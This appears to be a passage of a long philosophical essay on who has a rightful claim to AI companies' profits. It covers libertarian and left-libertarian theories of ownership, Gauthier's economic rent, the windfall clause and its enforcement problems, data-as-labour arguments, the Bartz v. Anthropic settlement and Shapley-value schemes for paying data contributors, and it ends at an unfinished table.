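Cohen accused Nozick of a "blithe assumption" that the world starts out unowned and open to whoever gets there first. One could equally assume that it starts out belonging to everyone together. The first person to fence a field would then need other people's permission, and leaving them slightly better off wouldn't be enough, because they could have asked for half the gain. Nozick had anticipated this objection, and replied that people who believe in collective ownership also need an argument for it, such as an explanation of why the inhabitants of an oil-rich region have rights over its oil that people elsewhere don't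 have.

In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012), Eric Mack defends Nozick's starting point. He argues that it is not irresponsible to withhold belief in a natural right to the earth until someone gives a good argument for it. This is fair, but it does not establish that one person may take part of the earth and exclude everyone else, a claim that also needs an argument.

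Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people fully own themselves, so nobody may use their bodies or compel their labour without consent, but they deny that this gives anyone a right to an unequal share of natural resources. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka apply one principle to people and an independent one to things that no person made. They argue that a gifted farmer may have a plausible claim to a larger harvest, but that talent is a much weaker reason for having more than an equal share of unowned land.

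Steiner and Michael Otsuka disagree about what equality requires. Steiner would let anyone take natural resources, provided they pay the other members of society equal shares of what the rights to those resources would sell for in a competitive market. Otsuka would let people take only as much as leaves everyone with an equally valuable opportunity for a good life, so someone with a severe disability would get more than an equal share of resources. Both versions apply across national borders. But even if the example firm's whole surplus came from natural resources, dividing it equally among everyone alive would give each person only about $3 a year.

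In *Left-Libertarianism*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004) doubts that this is a distinct theory. She describes it as an effort to use the premises of the libertarian right to support the politics of the egalitarian left, and suspects that it is really "liberal egalitarianism in drag". Vallentyne and colleagues agree that they are liberal egalitarians, but say their theory differs from Rawls's because it starts with how anyone comes to own natural resources.

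Rawls would tax an AI developer's surplus at whatever rate most helped the worst-off, wherever the surplus came from. Steiner would ask how much of it came from natural resources, and would leave the researchers what their own labour added. If nearly all of the $25 billion came from labour, a left-libertarian could let the firm keep more of it than Rawls would.

### Whether human writing is a natural resource

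In the strict sense, a natural resource is something that no human has transformed, such as unimproved land or ore in the ground, so a library doesn't qualify. But Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, extend the term to abandoned property. They also believe that the dead have no rights, so they count whatever a person still owns at death as abandoned and hold that everyone has an equal claim to it. By this reasoning, the works of Shakespeare are natural resources, like land and sunlight, and so is a novel published last year if its author has died still holding the rights.

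Even if the dead have no right to leave property, a living author can transfer the rights to her work to her daughter now, with effect from her own death. Steiner and Vallentyne accept that this gift may be valid, so they expect that denying the dead that right would make little practical difference in most cases. Work by living writers is also not part of the common stock, since people own what they make from materials they own. So part of a large model's training data is common, and part belongs to particular people who have a better claim to payment than the public does.

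The firm doesn't necessarily owe anything even for the common part. Steiner and Vallentyne would let anyone use an unowned resource as long as this doesn't harm someone who is left with less than an equal opportunity. Training a model on *Hamlet* doesn't stop anyone else from using the play. Steiner's other test, what the firm's exclusive rights would fetch, leads to the same conclusion, because the firm claims no exclusive right to *Hamlet*, and nobody would pay for a right that everyone already has. A data centre, by contrast, uses land and cooling water, which are natural resources that others can't use at the same time.

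A left-libertarian who wants the public to share in the surplus has one promising reply, which is to equalise the value of people's opportunities to improve resources as well as the value of the unimproved resources. Vallentyne and colleagues mention a disagreement about whether to include these opportunities. Anyone can read the old books, but very few can turn them into a language model, and the chance to do so is worth less once another firm has won the customers with a successful model. If that opportunity counts, people who never had the chips to use it may have a claim. I don't know how anyone would calculate its value, which would have to exclude whatever came from the firm's skill.

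A developer could also meet some of its obligations by sharing knowledge. Steiner and Vallentyne think that people who use more than their share of oil or clean air may compensate by adding technology and knowledge for all to use. Published model weights and research papers would count towards this. Secret weights would count for less, though cheap access to the model might count for something.

### Rent on a scarce talent

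Gauthier's argument for sharing the surplus doesn't depend on natural resources. He thought that people have a right to use their talents as they choose, but not to the economic rent that scarce talents bring in. His definition of rent is close to the usual one. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992), also by Mack, applies it to Chamberlain, assuming that he would play for $30,003 if he couldn't get more. His rent is then nearly $220,000 of the $250,000, minus whatever it took to persuade him to develop his skill. Gauthier would let society share this amount because Chamberlain would still play voluntarily and didn't create the scarcity that makes his skill so valuable.

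Gauthier proposed dividing such gains by a rule called minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming as much of the surplus as it could get without driving the others away. Its relative concession is the fraction of this claim that it gives up, and the best division makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. If the firm and the public could each claim the whole $25 billion, each would give up half and get $12.5 billion. If the researchers counted as a third party with the same claim, each party would give up two-thirds and get about $8.3 billion. The rule is precise once the parties are known, but people who argue about AI profits mostly disagree about who the parties are.

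One of Mack's replies is that the scarcity of a talent may not be an accident, because people often train for years in a skill that they expect to be scarce. This is true of many AI researchers, although Gauthier can count the income needed to get them to train as a cost rather than as rent.

Rent also helps determine where talented people work. If Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport are each allowed to offer Chamberlain no more than $30,003, he has no financial reason to go where fans value him most, and he may pick the city with the best beaches. Mack adds that such a limit restricts the freedom of cities that want to bid more for him, whether or not it also restricts his own.

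This is a good objection to taking all of the rent but a weaker one to sharing it. Suppose a researcher would work anywhere for $400,000, and two AI companies offer her $2 million and $3 million. If the government takes half of what she earns above $400,000, she keeps $1.2 million from one company or $1.7 million from the other, so she would still choose the higher offer. The tax would make untaxed attractions, such as the weather, matter somewhat more.

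Mack also objects that customers collect rent by the same definition. If Chamberlain's fans would have paid $300,000 to watch him and paid only $250,000, they kept $50,000 of value beyond what it took to get them to buy tickets. The law firm that pays $1 million for a model and saves $3 million likewise keeps $2 million, and hardly anyone proposes that it hand over part of that. Gauthier could limit his claim to rent from scarcity, but buyers can be scarce too. If only a few companies are large enough to buy a very expensive AI service, they can push its price down and keep some of the surplus that would otherwise have gone to the developer.

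## From 2014: the windfall clause

Gauthier's rule for dividing a surplus works only once people agree who the parties are. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that AI firms could act without that agreement by promising in advance to share any enormous profit they earned.

Bostrom started from a "common good principle", which held that developers should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm could follow this principle by adopting a windfall clause. Its shareholders would receive profits as usual up to a very high ceiling (he suggested a trillion dollars a year), and all of humanity would receive the rest, perhaps in equal shares. He thought the promise would cost almost nothing because any one firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling. Countries could make a similar promise about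 their share of world output, and governments might later write the idea into law.

For several years nobody took this idea much further. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe, a policy researcher, recalls that people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford liked the idea but weren't sure that company directors could lawfully make such a promise. He looked into the law as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that they could. A short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), set out the mechanism, and a full report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) expanded on it.

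### What a firm would owe

The amount a firm owes depends on its yearly profit as a share of gross world product, which is the total output of all countries. A fixed sum like Bostrom's trillion dollars would be a shrinking share of the world economy as it grew. The table lists the brackets from the short paper, with dollar amounts based on a gross world product of $120 trillion.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Share of profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
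|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues count all income before tax, so the clause applies to the example firm's accounting profit of $40 billion, not its surplus of $25 billion. That profit is about 0.03 percent of gross world product, so the firm owes nothing, and its profits would have to triple before it owed anything.

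A firm with a profit of 2 percent of gross world product would make $2.4 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion. In total it would owe $250.8 billion, a little over 10 percent of its profit, and keep about $2.15 trillion. Under Bostrom's version it would give away $1.4 trillion, more than five times as much, but it would gain nothing from earning more.

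No technology company had come near these levels when the report appeared. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of gross world product, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm that reached even the second bracket. If Anthropic had signed such a clause and made the $150 billion a year needed to justify its offer price, it would owe $300 million.

The brackets are meant to meet six requirements. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a firm owes, and the amount should adjust to the size of the world economy and be large enough to help with the problems a windfall causes. A firm should always be better off earning more, and signing shouldn't put it far behind rivals that haven't signed. The firm should also pay something before it reaches a true windfall, which is why there is a 1 percent bracket. Small early payments let everyone practise while little is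 at stake, and they make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. O'Keefe and his co-authors offer the numbers only as an illustration.

### The price of an early promise

The short paper also estimates what signing would have cost a firm in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that the firm has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year for ever. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1 percent chance of having to make them costs $649 million.

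They compare this with the $414 million (also in 2010 dollars) that the drug company Gilead, then the largest corporate donor, gave away in 2015, and find the clause about 60 percent more expensive. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because Gilead's figure is for one year, while the $649 million covers every payment the firm might ever make. At 10 percent interest, $649 million is equivalent to about $65 million a year.

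But the cost rises quickly as a windfall gets closer. If the same firm had a 10 percent chance of starting those payments in 15 years, the promise would cost it about $100 billion. A firm that expects a windfall therefore has a strong reason not to sign, and O'Keefe treats willingness to sign as mild evidence that a firm doesn't expect one soon.

### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of an American company can lawfully promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though they manage other people's money and must act in the company's interest. The argument rests mainly on the law of Delaware, where more large US companies are registered than in any other state. Under the business judgment rule, courts there leave a decision alone if the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves properly and rationally believed that the decision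 would benefit the company. The benefit can be as vague as goodwill.

Delaware courts also require corporate gifts to be reasonable. Their guide is the limit on tax deductions for company donations, which the report gives as 10 percent of taxable income. They have applied the requirement leniently. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court approved a settlement that included a company's gift to a museum that, by O'Keefe's description, more or less housed a director's own art collection. One side put the gift at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent, and the court didn't decide which was right.

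A firm in the third bracket could easily exceed 10 percent. The report's answer is that courts should judge a promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. In 2005, for example, Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of stock options, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

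This argument is convincing for a firm that signs early. The promise is lawful because it costs the firm little, so directors who could already see a windfall coming probably couldn't justify making it. After a firm signs, shareholders would generally have three years to sue, and American courts tend to enforce pledges to charity if the recipient could reasonably rely on them.

The directors must also be able to say what the company gets in return. The report suggests goodwill among customers, an advantage in hiring, and protection from hostile governments. It cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. If that held for AI researchers, they would be paying for part of the promise through lower wages.

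### Who would get the money

The report sketches three bodies that could distribute the money. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. An AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. A Windfall Trust would hold the money in equal shares for everyone alive.

The $250.8 billion would give each person about $31 a year if it were divided equally among eight billion people, or about $358 if it went only to 700 million of the world's poorest. The Windfall Trust later became a separate project, and its planners gave more priority to the poorest. In Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, all of humanity would own the trust's assets, but the trust would pay a basic income to the poorest first and gradually raise the income floor.

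These schemes must all choose between doing the most good and giving people a say. Experts might spend nearly everything in a few very poor countries, and people elsewhere might ask why money promised to all humanity never reached them. The report suggests elected managers, a role for international organisations, or a right for individuals to challenge decisions in court.

### How a promise could change the race

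The clause might also affect how carefully firms develop AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing mathematical model of a race between developers. Each firm has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

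If the winner's safety is s, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e) × s, where e is the firms' enmity. Enmity measures how bad it is for a firm if a rival wins, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it is 0.4. At that level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to win, for a payoff of about 0.2. It gets the same payoff by staying behind, since half of 0.4 is 0.2. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win.

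The clause adds two more numbers. The pledged windfall, t, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures how bad it is for a firm if that money goes to good causes, on the same scale as enmity between firms. The payoffs become:

Winner: (1 − t × d) × s

Loser: ((1 − t) × (1 − e) + t × (1 − d)) × s

Losing is now less bad because some of the prize goes to causes the loser prefers to its rival. The runner-up has less reason to skimp on safety, so the leader can be safer and still win. The table continues the example with a donation enmity of 0.2.

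| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader does better by giving away most of the prize, because doing so makes a prize much more likely to exist. This doesn't require much altruism. If the firms valued a donation no more than a rival's victory, so that d was also 0.5, a pledge of 75 percent would still remove the risk and raise the leader's payoff to about 0.63.

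Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors or because losing is worse. In a moderately dangerous race between two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, both gain from pledging the whole prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. Once firms know who is ahead, at least one version of the clause benefits all of them whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less. The leader may then wish it had pledged less, but it usually still prefers the clause to no clause.

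The large gains in safety come from pledges far above those in the 2020 report. Under that report's terms, a firm earning 2 percent of gross world product would give away about a tenth of its profit, which in the example raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 0.40 to 0.44. The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout could block it.

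### A gift, an insurance policy or a debt

People can donate only what belongs to them. A firm that promises to donate part of its profits therefore treats all of them as belonging to it or its shareholders until it gives some away. Nozick would have no objection, since people entitled to their holdings may give them away. Someone who doubts that the developer has a good claim to the surplus may find the word "donate" presumptuous.

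One case in the report's history of corporate giving makes that doubt hard to avoid. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company called its offer a gift, but Paine would have said that it owed rent because the uranium came out of Congolese ground.

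On the most natural reading, the windfall clause is a gift too. The report calls signing it "supererogatory" (good but beyond what duty requires) and compares it with pledges by billionaires to give away half their wealth. The legal argument also depends on this reading. It treats each payment as a donation that directors may make because it helps the company, for example by improving staff morale, which would be a strange reason to give for repaying a debt.

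Some evidence also supports reading the clause as insurance. The report says the money could work as "unemployability insurance" for people who lose their jobs to AI, and in the Future of Life Institute interview O'Keefe describes the clause as a sort of insurance scheme for countries that might otherwise lose out. He also sees a "Rawlsian or Harsanyian motivation", since people who didn't know which country they would live in would want the gains spread more evenly. The clause's timing fits this reading well, because insurance has to be in place before anyone knows who will need it.

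But the firms wouldn't be insuring one another, because the winner would pay everyone in the world or a charitable fund, and the losing firms' shareholders would get almost nothing back. Ten equally placed firms, each with a one-in-ten chance of winning, could insure themselves by agreeing that the winner would pay the losers. In *FHI Report*, a forum discussion of the proposal, a commenter suggests an agreement that would protect the shareholders of every firm that joined. O'Keefe replies that it might break antitrust law. He also doubts that firms need such protection, because investors can buy shares in several of them.

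The public would be insured more directly, but it would pay no obvious premium. One could count its acceptance of the risks of AI development, or its willingness to leave successful firms alone, as the premium. The payments also depend on one firm's profits, not on how many people have lost their jobs. If AI put millions out of work while competition kept every developer's profits low, they would receive nothing under the clause.

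On the third reading, the clause partly repays a debt of justice. The best support for this reading is in the report's reply to the worry about innovation. The public has heavily subsidised AI by funding basic research, educating engineers and building infrastructure, so O'Keefe and colleagues think it appropriate for the public to "recoup some of that investment". They add in the conclusion that humanity as a whole will have borne the risks along the way.

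The brackets don't suit a debt, though, because a debt doesn't depend on the debtor becoming extremely rich. If the example firm owes something for publicly funded research, it already owes it on a surplus of $25 billion. The firm also wouldn't be free to refuse a debt, and would owe it to particular creditors, such as the taxpayers who funded the research or the people whose writing the firm used. A fund that spent the money on malaria prevention might pay none of them.

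The text therefore best supports the view that the firm would be making a gift. The reasons for wanting firms to give are mostly about consequences. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, extreme inequality may cause unrest, and a few shareholders could gain too much political power. Someone who thinks firms owe the money can still welcome the clause as a way to collect some of it, but may resent the firm getting credit for generosity.

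The report also treats who should benefit from advanced AI and who should control it as separate questions, and discusses almost only the first. A developer that signed the clause and paid in full would still own its models and decide how to use them.

### Making a rich firm pay

In a 2020 critique that later appeared as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that the clause would be very hard to enforce. He imagines a signatory that makes $11 trillion a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape its promise for that year alone. If the people who drafted the clause had $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. He compares this with McDonald's libel case against two campaigners in Britain. They spent about £30,000 over ten years and the company allegedly spent several million, a ratio of less than a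 thousand to one.

Leike's calculations fit Bostrom's version, in which the firm would give away all profits above a trillion dollars. Under the brackets in the short paper, a firm with profits of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, which is still easily enough to pay for a long search for loopholes. One reader of his critique replies that legal spending has diminishing returns, since a court case eventually depends on the evidence and the judge. That is true in court, but a firm this rich might also influence who writes the laws. The report acknowledges the danger and suggests that the firm should have to pay the other side's lawyers and that the recipients should own part of the firm.

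Even an honest court might not help much. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, considers what would happen in England if a firm broke its promise shortly before the windfall arrived. The court would normally award damages based on the chance the recipients had lost, and might award nothing if it considered a windfall "remote speculation". If the promised payments would in fact have been worth $500 billion, but the judge thought a windfall had only a 2 percent chance of happening, the damages would be $10 billion and the firm would save $490 billion by breaking its promise.

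The essay proposes that a panel of experts should estimate the chance of a windfall, but a firm could insist on appointing sceptics. The firm might do better to promise a special class of shares instead of money. English courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something unique than to keep a promise to pay, because damages can usually compensate for unpaid money.

A firm might also try to escape the clause by moving its profits elsewhere. The report addresses the simplest methods by counting the profits of all subsidiaries together and by noting that a company can't lawfully pay dividends out of money it owes. It also argues that a signatory would gain little by selling its AI to a firm that hadn't signed, because the price would count as profit and the signatory would have to give away part of it.

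This answer works if the sale happens late and for cash. The law student describes an early sale, before outsiders realise what the AI is worth. The buyer pays in its own shares, which go straight to the seller's shareholders. To undo the deal, the recipients would have to prove the AI's true value at the time and show that the buyer acted in bad faith.

O'Keefe now prefers a trigger based on a company's market value, because managers can easily reduce profits by spending more but rarely want to push down the share price. The drawback is that a company can have a high market value while losing money. The 1 percent threshold applied to market value would be $1.2 trillion, and Anthropic would have passed it with its $1.5 trillion share offering, although it had just reported an operating loss. The thresholds would have to be much higher, or the firm would have to pay in shares instead of cash.

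### The high threshold

Most AI firms would probably never owe anything under the clause. "The Windfall Clause" accepts this, since the clause is meant for an unlikely and extreme case and leaves more ordinary inequality to other policies. But the threshold applies to each firm separately. If ten firms each earned 0.9 percent of gross world product, they would owe $9.6 billion each, or $96 billion together. A single firm with the same total profit would owe about $1.93 trillion, twenty times as much. Shareholders would have earned the same total in both cases, and the public might need help just as badly.

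A lower threshold would make the promise more expensive, so fewer firms would sign, and it might discourage investment. In the forum discussion, the commenter Larks describes a project that would return 20 percent before tax. After a 25 percent tax and a 50 percent donation, the return is 5 percent, and investors would probably turn the project down. But the 50 percent rate applies only to profits above a tenth of gross world product. In the 20 percent bracket, the return would be 11 percent.

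O'Keefe concedes that the clause would discourage some innovation, but thinks its benefits probably outweigh this. One option in the report is to give new shares a better claim to the windfall, to stop investors from moving to firms that haven't signed. Larks warns that if new shares were exempt altogether, a start-up could raise money by selling them until the original shares were about 1 percent of the total, and then buy back the original shares.

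### Private choices and public taxes

Firms are more likely to sign if they have some influence over how the money is spent. The report allows for this, but it conflicts with the report's aim of keeping the money free of parochial influence. A firm that chooses the recipients can favour causes that help its business or flatter its founders. If its leaders expect to direct hundreds of billions of dollars, the clause could also make winning the race more attractive to them. Current practice leaves firms plenty of control. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic is setting up its fund as a wholly owned company rather than a nonprofit foundation.

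A tax would leave the choice to elected governments. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that this is often more legitimate, and say that the clause isn't meant to replace taxation. But one reason they give for a firm to sign is that governments may be less likely to tax or expropriate it if it has promised to share. Larks accuses them of contradicting themselves. O'Keefe answers that the clause can't legally prevent a tax but would probably make one less likely.

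That is consistent, but it means part of what attracts the firm could cost the public money. For the firm earning $2.4 trillion, a profit tax increase of about 10.5 percentage points would raise as much as the clause. If signing persuaded a government to give up a larger increase, the public as a whole would lose. Signing would be an even better bargain for the owners of the example firm, which could enjoy the goodwill for years without paying anything.

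The best reply is that the tax and the clause would help different people. A country spends most of its tax revenue on its own citizens, while the clause could pay people in countries that have no AI company to tax. The clause also needs only a few firms to agree, not a legislature. The report tentatively suggests that a fair and widely accepted global tax, if one ever exists, should replace the clause, perhaps with an independent body to judge whether a particular tax qualifies.

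The Windfall Trust has since turned towards governments. In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute was making it a separate nonprofit, still with the aim of paying people an income. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system. But CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes the organisation as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for the economic effects of AI, and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* surveys a broad range of possible policies. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists policy projects that include the trust's national working groups and a study of how to tax an economy transformed by AI.

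## From 2018: claims based on the use of other people's work as training data

Under the windfall clause, a firm gives away money that counts as its own. Some people think part of that money was never the firm's, because the firm built its model from things they had written, drawn or typed. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues presented this as a complaint about wages, arguing that people who produce data are workers and that the companies using the data don't pay them.

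### Unpaid work

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues thought technology companies treated data as a kind of capital. When someone searches for a restaurant, names a friend in a photograph or corrects a bad translation, the company keeps the record without treating it as the person's work. The person gets a free service but no money. The researchers thought that if companies paid for data as they pay for other work, people might supply more of it and take more care over it, and some of those who lose jobs to AI could earn a living this way. A single user can't bargain with a company the size of Google, so users would need something like a trade union.

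A company can answer that it compensates people with free email and maps. That may be a fair answer from Google, but not from a developer that copied a programmer's explanations from somebody else's website, because the developer gave the programmer nothing.

Treating data as labour also limits what its producers can claim, because labour earns a wage and a wage is a cost. Suppose fair pay for all the data in the example firm's model came to $10 billion a year. The surplus would fall from $25 billion to $15 billion, and the argument would not entitle the data workers to any of what remained. If data is labour, then, the surplus is smaller than it looks. The argument requires some way to work out a fair wage for contributions such as forum comments, but not a theory of who owns a surplus.

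*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) raises a different worry, that people short of cash would be the first to sell protections that everyone should be able to keep. This is a serious objection to a market in medical records or private messages, but it hardly applies to a novel, which its author probably wrote to sell.

### Paintings, clicks and the English language

Developers use at least three kinds of data: works by identifiable people, by-products of ordinary life online, and the language and knowledge that everyone shares. The political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) argues in *Collective ownership of AI* that paying individuals makes sense for the works but not for the by-products.

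Furendal's example of an identifiable author is Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who had put many fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions. The descriptions made the pictures unusually useful for training, and in 2022 people noticed that image generators often imitated his style. Rutkowski can identify his pictures and point to their influence. Furendal thinks a licensing scheme could fairly easily pay people like him, as Adobe has paid people for short videos of themselves walking or opening a door. Such a scheme would not change who owns the models, though it might make some developers unprofitable.

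By-products include clicks, searches, locations and casual posts. Furendal sees two obstacles to paying individuals for them, one of which is that a single person's data is "practically worthless" until someone combines it with many other people's. Most people who sell their data through companies set up to help them earn between $5 and $15 a month.

The other obstacle is that people agreed to terms of service that gave companies rights over their data. Programmers have answered one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to the answers, contributors complained, and the company pointed to a clause in its terms that made the answers its property. Furendal replies that someone who accepted that clause years earlier could not have known they were giving up training data.

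A small calculation shows how data can be worthless one person at a time and still be valuable. Suppose a model's value depends on the number of contributors, n, as follows:

Value = c × n^0.1

Here c is a constant. Doubling the number of contributors raises the value by only about 7 percent. If the developer paid everyone what the last contributor added, together they would get a tenth of the value, and each would get almost nothing. But if they all withdrew, the model would lose its entire value. Their claim therefore depends heavily on whether they bargain separately or together, and the formula doesn't show which is fair.

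No author can license the shared stock of language, facts and old books. Furendal concludes that training data in general is best understood as a "digital commons", which developers have enclosed much as landowners once enclosed fields. Like Paine, he thinks those who enclose a common owe compensation to everyone, which would give someone who has never posted anything online as good a claim as Rutkowski.

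That makes the argument more inclusive, but it also means the argument no longer rests on labour. Rutkowski might reasonably object that his pictures belong to him, not to humanity. Furendal also says that the argument from the commons supports only fair compensation, which a basic income or a capital grant could provide without changing who owns AI companies.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The best-known legal dispute over authored works began in 2024, when Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

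In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, which American law allows without the owner's permission, and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. But he held that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies, whatever it later did with them.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the payment is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books. The settlement covers far fewer than seven million books, partly because many of the files were duplicates and because it includes only books with a timely US copyright registration.

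*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports first payments of $2,203.56 per book in the week of November 23, with half going to the author by default if the book has a traditional publisher. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, this instalment is about 70 percent of the award, and the rest will follow Anthropic's final deposit. That $450 million deposit fell due within 30 days of the company's share sale, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Two law firms are still appealing an order that excluded them from the lawyers' fees, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports.

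Morally, the payment addresses a wrong in how Anthropic acquired the books. At $20 a copy, 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million, and under Alsup's ruling Anthropic could then have trained on them without paying anything more. The authors are getting about 150 times that price, which more than replaces lost sales and reflects what each side risked in court. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $360 million to $72 billion for this many books.

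The payment doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits or on how much its models learned from each book. The company must destroy the pirated files, but it keeps its models and everything they earn. The $1.5 billion is a thousandth of the valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares. An author who accepts the money can no longer complain about the piracy, but she can still believe that a developer owes something for training on a book it bought. Alsup rejected that claim as a matter of law, and the settlement didn't change that ruling.

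Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also found for a developer, Meta, but mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Under Nozick's proviso, losing customers to a competitor isn't a wrong, so Chhabria's reasoning could give authors a legal claim that Nozick would deny them.

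### Shares in proportion to contribution

Anthropic's leaders discussed sharing profits with data producers in the company's first year. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes an internal memo from the summer of 2021, which became public as an exhibit in the Bartz case. The memo's unnamed author proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company, in which data suppliers would hold shares according to how much they had contributed. Notes in the margins show that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, took the idea seriously.

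RadicalxChange, a group that designs new forms of market and ownership, says that no AI company has since built or publicly proposed such a scheme. A firm that paid for data would have to compete with firms that trained on the same data without paying. It would also have to decide how much each contributor should get.

*Compensation Design* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Wang, Deng and colleagues to divide the revenue from a model's output among copyright owners by Shapley value. An owner's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the owners could join. Calculating it exactly requires estimating how well the model would perform if it were trained on the work of each possible combination of owners. Thirty owners can form more than a billion combinations, and a real model's training data has millions of copyright owners.

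*AME* (2026), which extends the method to people who supply models and fine-tuning as well as data, notes that averaging can also give weak contributors undeserved shares, because it counts what they add to small groups as well as large ones. A poor drawing adds nothing to a model already trained on a million good ones, but it may seem useful beside two other poor drawings.

Payment is easier to arrange when a model looks something up while answering a question, because the developer can record which pages it used. *Compensation Design* describes a scheme called Index that pays publishers and independent creators in such cases, based on estimated Shapley values. Quartz (2026) reports that most early licensing deals paid publishers a flat annual fee for training, while publishers now get paid when an AI system fetches their content. This helps a newspaper with fresh stories but does little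 for the author of a book that a model learned from years ago.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag doubts that a collecting society, like those that distribute royalties to songwriters, could work for training data. Nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an answer, so the society couldn't link payments to use. He expects it would mostly pay large rights holders that already have deals, and would function more like a tax.

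Weyl co-wrote the 2018 paper on data as labour. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, he and Castro Fernandez agree that earlier valuation methods are impractical, but argue that developers don't need to trace every work because they already produce two sets of figures that could be used to set prices. One is the data mixture, the proportions of different sources in the training data. A developer that repeats good journalism many times and uses only a fraction of available social media comments shows how much more it values the journalism. The other is scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data or computing power. Combined with some economic theory, these laws give the share of the model's value that comes from data.

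In a simple version with invented figures, 10 percent more data would raise the value of the example firm's model by 1 percent, and 10 percent more computing power would raise it by 4 percent. If data and computing power shared all the credit in that ratio, data would get a fifth of the surplus, or $5 billion. The mixture then determines how the $5 billion is divided.

| Source | Words available | Share of the mixture | Yearly payment | Payment per million words |
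|---|---|---|---|---|
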